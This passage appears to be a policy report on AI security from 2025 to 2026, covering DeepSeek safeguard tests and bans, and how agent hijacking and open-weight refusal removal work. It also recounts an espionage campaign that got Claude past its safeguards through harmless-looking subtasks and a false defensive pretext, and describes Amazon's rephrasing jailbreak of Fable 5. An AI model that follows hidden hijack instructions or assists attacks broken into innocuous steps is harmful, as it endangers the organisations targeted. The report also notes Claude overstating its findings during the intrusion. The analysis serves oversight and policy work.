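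Cisco's test could not show whether DeepSeek's cheap training methods had compromised its safeguards, as Cisco suggested they might have. Llama 3.1, which cost far more to train, did almost as badly. A reader commenting under Cisco's post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards. The test also measured how often R1 complied with requests, but not whether its answers would have helped a criminal more than a web search. Cisco had a commercial interest too, since it recommended that businesses buy third-party filters and sells such a product itself.

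The cloud security company Wiz checked about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing addresses for unusual openings and within minutes found a database that anyone could enter without a password. One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, with users' chat histories and secret keys in plain text. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz only ran queries to see what the database contained, so it did not establish how much further an attacker could have gone.

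The exposed database was a conventional security failure, and it was handled in the usual way. Wiz told DeepSeek privately, DeepSeek promptly closed the database, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. The chat histories would have been exposed even if R1 had refused every harmful request in HarmBench. Few comparable channels existed for reporting jailbreaks, and later in 2025 researchers proposed creating more.

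In the third finding, Feroot Security, a Canadian company, identified heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page that pointed to identity-checking systems at China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. In 2019, US regulators had refused China Mobile permission to operate, citing national security. The Associated Press asked two academic specialists to check the code before publishing the story on 5 February, and both confirmed the link, as Tau (2025) reported in *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile*.

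Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule out that it happened for other users or login methods. They examined only the website, not the phone app. DeepSeek's privacy policy already acknowledged that the company stored data in China, but Feroot found a more direct connection to a state-owned company.

### What officials cited

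The table sets the findings beside a selection of government actions.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Concern or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy tells personnel not to use DeepSeek | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| 29 January | **Wiz publishes its finding** | Exposed company database |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority blocks DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about how the company handles personal data |
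| 31 January | **Cisco publishes its finding** | Weak safeguards in the model |
| 31 January | Texas bans DeepSeek from state government devices | Data harvesting and Chinese government influence |
| 4 February | Australia bans it from federal government systems | Data collection and a foreign government's power to demand the data |
| 5 February | **Feroot's finding becomes public** | Website code linked to China Mobile |
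| 6 February | Two members of the US House announce a ban on federal devices | The China Mobile link and data collection |
| 10 February | New York bans it from state government devices | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| 15 February | South Korea suspends new downloads of the app | Failure to comply with privacy law |

The Navy acted before any of the three findings was public. Italy's regulator sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January, the day before Wiz published, and blocked it the day after publication. Texas acted the same day Cisco published, but the reasons it gave were unrelated to jailbreaks. News of the exposed database may well have made officials more anxious about data, but none of these restrictions depended on it. Officials would have had the same objections about where the app's data went even if its safeguards had been flawless.

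The House bill has the clearest link to a published finding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) had 17 co-sponsors from both parties when Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, formally introduced it on 7 February. Fortune (2025) reported that the push for the bill came after the China Mobile reports, and its sponsors cited those reports in their press release, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025).

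The sponsors also went beyond Feroot's evidence. Gottheimer said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was "using DeepSeek to steal the sensitive data of U.S. citizens", but Feroot had found code that could send login data and had not seen it send any. Darin LaHood, the Republican co-sponsor, said the bill would remove the app from federal workers' phones, although Feroot and the academics had analysed only the website. Neither sponsor mentioned Cisco's test. President Trump, however, called DeepSeek "a good development" at the time, according to Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns*.

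South Korea's action was the one most clearly based on data protection. Its Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek at the end of January to ask what data the company collected and where the data went. DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and new downloads stopped on 15 February while the company worked on compliance. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data, including the text of prompts, to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The legal basis for the suspension and the condition for lifting it both concerned privacy, not the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

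### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its own test results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

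CAISI also combined openly malicious requests with a widely known jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, went along with 94% of them, while the American models went along with only 8%. Another set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

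These two weaknesses call for different responses. A hijacked agent harms the person or organisation using it, so a government department has good reason to avoid the model. A jailbreak mainly endangers other people, and banning the model from government devices does not stop criminals from running it on their own computers.

CAISI's larger comparison was better evidence than Cisco's test of 50 requests, and it supported the same conclusion. In its summary, CAISI said the security shortcomings might pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security, but it did not recommend a ban or other restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He also presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the announcement partly served to promote American products.

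In December 2025, Congress used the annual defence law to order the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The law defines the banned products by their developers and where those developers are based, so a better result than the 94% CAISI reported would not have exempted DeepSeek.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's subsequent reports paid more attention to what Chinese models could do, and two of them included no jailbreak results.

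| Published | Model and developer | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Below leading American models | No jailbreak results |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% on a set of hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | No jailbreak results |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no requests to develop exploits |
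| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Average of 17 steps out of 32 in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not prevent exploit development |

The research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, it reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area it tested, including cyberattacks. A publicly available jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro without fixing this known weakness, so in this case publication did not lead to the fix that supporters of full disclosure would expect.

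GLM-5.2 did better. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a jailbreak can get an answer that is of little use. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. This is another example of the dual-use problem, because the requests looked much like those of a professional tester.

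CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report that K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test.

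US officials considered restrictions that July. The options included procurement rules and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which limits American exports to the organisations on it. US officials were at least as worried about Chinese models' low prices and growing popularity as about their safeguards. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argued against both imposing an outright ban and ignoring the security risks.

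In September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of training their models on answers extracted from American ones. The advice was for the American companies whose models the six had used.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. They cited the judgement of CAISI's parent agency that Z.ai's newest model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Their recommendations included building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use and sharing threat information. The agency's judgement was about what the model could do. Whether it could be jailbroken hardly mattered, because users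 can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether.

### Why a weakness in an open-weight model cannot be recalled

Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every customer at once, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who has already downloaded the old one can keep using and sharing it.

The safeguards are also easier to remove. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans operate outside the model, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. The model's training to refuse is stored in the weights, but a user can undo it with further training or by editing the weights to suppress refusals, a method called abliteration. The House committees estimated that removing the refusals from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI therefore described its jailbreak tests as a lower bound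 on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), UK AISI called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". It estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use closed models to prepare during this gap. Privately warning the developer achieves less for open-weight models than for ordinary software, because even an excellent fix protects only people who choose to install it, and attackers won't install it.

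The best time to act on a finding is before a model's release. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after that. Governments also have difficulty controlling models with published weights. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, yet its own CAISI later downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce.

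Legitimate users benefit when a model's release can't be reversed. They can keep their data on their own machines, and no company or government can switch the model off. When Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, investigated a breach in 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Attackers have the same freedom. The House committees cited public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 had used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

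### The espionage campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a hacking campaign in mid-September, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic said the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

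The operators got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

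Anthropic's report was stronger evidence of danger than any of the DeepSeek tests, because real organisations had been attacked, but it was harder for outsiders to verify. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Security specialists complained that the report lacked technical indicators, such as internet addresses and malicious files, that other defenders could have used to check the account or look for the same intruders.

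Anthropic could see the campaign because Claude ran on its servers. The company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no records to examine or accounts to close.

Congress responded on 26 November, when the House Homeland Security Committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, and two subcommittee chairs asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, pressed him on why the company's systems had not automatically flagged the suspicious requests.

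No restriction on Claude followed. Anthropic had reported the misuse itself, after closing the accounts, so officials had no ongoing attack to stop. But a single patch could not remove the weakness that the operators had exploited, because a model given only one small task at a time can do little to detect the tasks' combined purpose. Later, in April 2026, the committee and the House Select Committee on China began an investigation into Chinese models and the American companies that used them (*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

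## January to early June 2026: stronger hacking ability and a new executive order

The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 got past its safeguards but then had to deal with its mistakes. By the spring of 2026 the best models were much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Jailbreaking one of these models could give an attacker far more help than a jailbreak would have given a year earlier.

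### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote exploits for many. Anthropic gave three examples:

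- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.
- FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

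The maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. For many of the flaws still unpatched, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but anyone can check that the two match once Anthropic publishes the description. Anthropic could therefore prove later what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

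Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other organisations were launch partners, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and wanted the partners to fix their software first. It would not release the model generally until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

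This was a staged release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019, but this time defenders had specific patches to write during the delay. On 22 May Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The slow part of the work was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. That October it moved the existing members into a wider scheme in which security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks.

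### How large the jump was

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on security, called it a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The main dispute was whether older models could do much the same work, in which case withholding Mythos Preview would give very little protection.

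UK AISI tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

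Nobody was defending the simulated network, as in the later test of Kimi K3. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but a later version completed both simulations.

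OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Three successes against one is weak evidence that the two models differ in ability. If they were equally good, four successes would split at least this unevenly between them about 58% of the time.

A better comparison needs more tests. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It separated finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that an attacker needs and that public discussion had often treated as one.

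Mythos Preview's exploitation ability was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5's was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI attributed this to some testers using an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and to both models scoring near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid any difference between them.

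The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also begun spending far more on the search, and Anthropic's credits paid for much of it. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Experience with particular software was mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this only partly supports the sceptics. Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data,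 support them more strongly. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the main advantages there were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The four false alarms at curl fit this poorly, but the reasoning is plausible, because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. This saves time for maintainers with thousands of reports to check, but writing exploits is also the skill an attacker most wants.

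Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that results still depended on how well people guided the models and checked their output. A jailbreak would therefore have helped a skilled intruder more than a beginner, at least that spring.

### Senator Warner's statement about classified systems

At a hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. According to Warner, Rudd said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users soon turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

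The NSA had reportedly used Mythos to probe its own classified networks for weaknesses, and no outsider had broken in, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said the quotation should not be read literally. In Joshi's view, the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and the article should have said so.

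The public record consists of Warner's second-hand account. When International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* covered the story, no government agency had publicly confirmed it and nobody had disclosed which systems the test involved. A takeover within hours would be broadly in line with the published results if the testers began inside a network, as in UK AISI's simulation, but well beyond them if they had to get in from outside, past people watching for intruders.

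Warner made the remark while arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, nine days after President Trump signed an order that left such testing voluntary. His advocacy is a reason to want the details before relying on his account, though it does not make the account false.

### How well safeguards held up in testing

After Fable 5's launch on 9 June, only safeguards kept the general public from using these hacking skills. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, gives a rough idea of how much difference the skills could make. It requires a model to carry out attacks from start to finish. In figures that Epoch AI collected, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, so a perfect jailbreak would have more than doubled a user's success rate on this test. The gain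 over GPT-5.5, which scored 26%, would have been smaller.

Few jailbreaks work perfectly, because the tricks that get a request past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. In an experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions without a jailbreak, 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

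The paper's main result, from January 2026, was that testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours, which was encouraging for defenders. In about 198,000 attempts, they found only one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and it took 30 hours to find. Against an older version of the classifiers, testers had found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts, and four worked on all eight questions.

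But all the questions in the January test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking requests are far more often dual use, so a developer can block weapons questions broadly while obstructing far fewer honest users. The testers in the bounty programme were also not the strongest possible attackers. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools, had found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version of the system in which nobody in the programme had found one.

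Automated attacks on safeguards improved further in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS.

GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking did much worse than Anthropic's had in January. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified.

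Those six hours are the time that a single successful attack took, so they shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 1,700, which is the total for everyone who took part, including all those who failed. The 30 hours spent on the best attack in January are a closer match, though the subjects and the attackers' skill still differed.

GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The finding was in some ways more serious than the one that led to the June order, because the jailbreak was universal and a government body, UK AISI, had found it. But OpenAI had arranged the testing and published the result itself.

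For Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing by outside bounty hunters had produced no universal jailbreak. It also reported that other outside testers had found none that worked on long agentic tasks, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial period. According to CNAS, UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. The two accounts are compatible if the extended version still failed on some tasks, but CNAS's account makes the safeguards seem weaker.

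Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. No other model the tester had examined did as well. The result is much more reassuring about amateurs who copy techniques from the internet than about people who can invent new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models called breaking the hacking safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that probably nobody could completely prevent universal jailbreaks. The company aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale damage. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic to these models, including from business customers, for 30 days.

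### Executive Order 14409

Federal officials had been working on their own response to these hacking skills. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after overnight objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want to put a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China. The draft had given the government up to 90 days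 of early access to new models, and the main change in the final order was to cut this to 30.

The order gave officials several tasks. The following relate most directly to AI and hacking, with due dates calculated from the order's 30-day and 60-day deadlines.

| Section | Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and widen access to AI security tools | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | 2 July |
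| 2(d) | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| 3(a) | Set up classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary scheme for early government access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The classified tests would establish how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models met that threshold, after consulting other officials. The government could share the results with developers and researchers, but outsiders couldn't check the method, whereas they can for most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

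Under the voluntary scheme, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as the companies in Project Glasswing. The public release could come much later. Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together. The order set no penalty for developers that chose not to take part.

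The clearinghouse in section 2(d) was for software flaws. It would coordinate the search for them so that groups did not duplicate or disrupt each other's work, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which patches should come first. Companies would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse was a reasonable thing to build, since Glasswing's partners were reporting flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. It later began work under the name Gold Eagle.

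The order did not set up anything comparable for model vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse's instructions do not mention jailbreaks, and the classified tests were to measure a model's hacking ability, not the strength of the safeguards around it. The order did not designate an agency for researchers to tell if they found a way past those safeguards, or give officials a procedure for judging how serious such a report was. Section 4 directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the order offered no protection to researchers who test models in good faith.

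Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. The wording ruled out such a system under section 3, but section 5 left intact any powers that agencies already had under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

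Critics disagreed about how voluntary the scheme would be in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its voluntary nature a fiction and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI. Parts of the scheme were not yet in place when officials received reports of a jailbreak of Fable 5, within days of its launch on 9 June. The clearinghouse was not due for another three weeks, and the classified tests were not due until August.

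## June 2026: the Amazon report and the order that followed

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had its safeguards against hacking lifted, was available only to organisations in Project Glasswing that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

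Amazon had a stake in the launch because its cloud business, AWS, began selling Fable 5 the same day (AWS, 2026). AWS told customers that Mythos 5 was the same model without the safety classifiers. This was a slight oversimplification, because Anthropic lifted safeguards subject by subject. For example, it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards.

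Anthropic ran Fable 5 through a set of hacking tests with the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 switched off. The classifiers stopped the model from making any progress, though nobody tried to evade them. In a separate test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task, and could backtrack and retry whenever the safeguards stopped it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that some had succeeded on simple ones.

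### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers began testing Fable 5 as soon as it was released and found a way past its safeguards within two days. They described the method in a report that Amazon shared privately with Anthropic and US officials. Amazon does not appear to have published the report since, and in June the company would not confirm that it had done the tests.

Most of what the public knows about the report therefore comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed it. Moussouris, the disclosure specialist from the Wassenaar talks, also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But she publicly opposed the order, and Anthropic, which chose to show her the report, is a party to the dispute.

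According to Moussouris, the researchers used code from open-source programs with publicly recorded flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When the researchers asked for repairs instead, the models made them. The researchers then took several further steps by hand to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

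Known and planted flaws are a sensible choice for this kind of test because the researchers can check the model's answers. A published flaw may have been in the model's training data, so a newly planted one is a better test of whether the model can find flaws on its own.

Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). The report therefore gave nobody a new way into a working system. But the researchers had chosen code whose flaws they already knew, so readers can infer little from the results about whether the technique could have found new ones.

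Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the findings were modest. He told The Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", as the technology news site GeekWire reported.

On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only the known, minor flaws. On 30 June it added the most serious item in the report, that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris described, since a common way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw. Moussouris said people could turn the scripts into proof-of-concept code (a program that shows an attack is possible) in several stages. The public accounts don't make clear how much of the demonstration was the model's work rather than the researchers'.

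Anthropic called the work in the report routine defence, but its draft framework lists writing exploit code as high-risk dual use, a category Fable 5 was supposed to block for everyone. A single demonstration of an exploit for a known flaw is a weak example of that category, though it was worth disclosing on 12 June, when the public was first trying to judge the order.

Under the definition used here, the technique was a narrow jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused the work when the researchers asked for it directly, then did much of it when they described it differently. Moussouris argued that it was not a bypass, because defenders need models to find a bug, fix it and test the fix. That argument bears more on how hard the weakness is to repair, since a filter that catches such requests will also catch requests from programmers who want their code fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that its new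 classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### Anthropic's test of other models

Anthropic tried to reproduce the report's results with less capable models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic named three models that found the same flaws and eight that reproduced the exploit demonstration.

| Model | Found the same flaws | Reproduced the demonstration |
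|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic said that many models had found the flaws and gave these three as examples, so "not stated" does not mean that a model failed. Every model that Anthropic tried reproduced the demonstration.

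This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers almost no new capability, since they could have got the same list of flaws, or the same piece of code, from a model already on sale. Opus 4.8, one of the three models named for finding the flaws, also takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, so the user might have got the same list even if the classifiers had worked perfectly.

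The test shows much less about what else the technique could have got Fable 5 to do. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could write the demonstration, so the task was too easy to distinguish a weak model from a strong one. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is true of the tasks in the report, but they were too easy to expose such capabilities even if the technique had removed every safeguard.

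A better test would use the technique on tasks that weaker models usually fail. One candidate is CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks and on which Mythos 5 succeeded more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 with the technique did no better than Opus 4.8, the classifiers would still be blocking nearly all of the extra ability. A score near Mythos 5's would mean that the technique gave access to the model's full ability. Anthropic reported no such result in its account of 30 June.

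A score closer to Opus 4.8's is plausible because a complete attack includes steps, such as moving from one machine to the next, that are hard to present as code repairs. The classifiers also check answers, so a harmless description of the request would not always be enough to get past them. But this is only how the safeguards should behave in theory, and officials deciding on 12 June had no published measurement to rely on.

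Anthropic also did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help each received. Outsiders can run most of the same models, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the code and prompts in Amazon's report.

### 11 and 12 June

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the government. Their Fortune article and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, from Axios, give the fullest accounts of the next two days. Both rely heavily on unnamed sources, many of them close to one side. The table combines the two accounts with the time Anthropic says the letter arrived. All times are Eastern.

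| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy mentions the jailbreak on a call with White House officials, then speaks to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | People familiar with Amazon |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon shares its report, and at least five other companies also call officials | People familiar with the events |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An administration official |
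| Friday, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A person at or close to Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Users have lost access | Axios |

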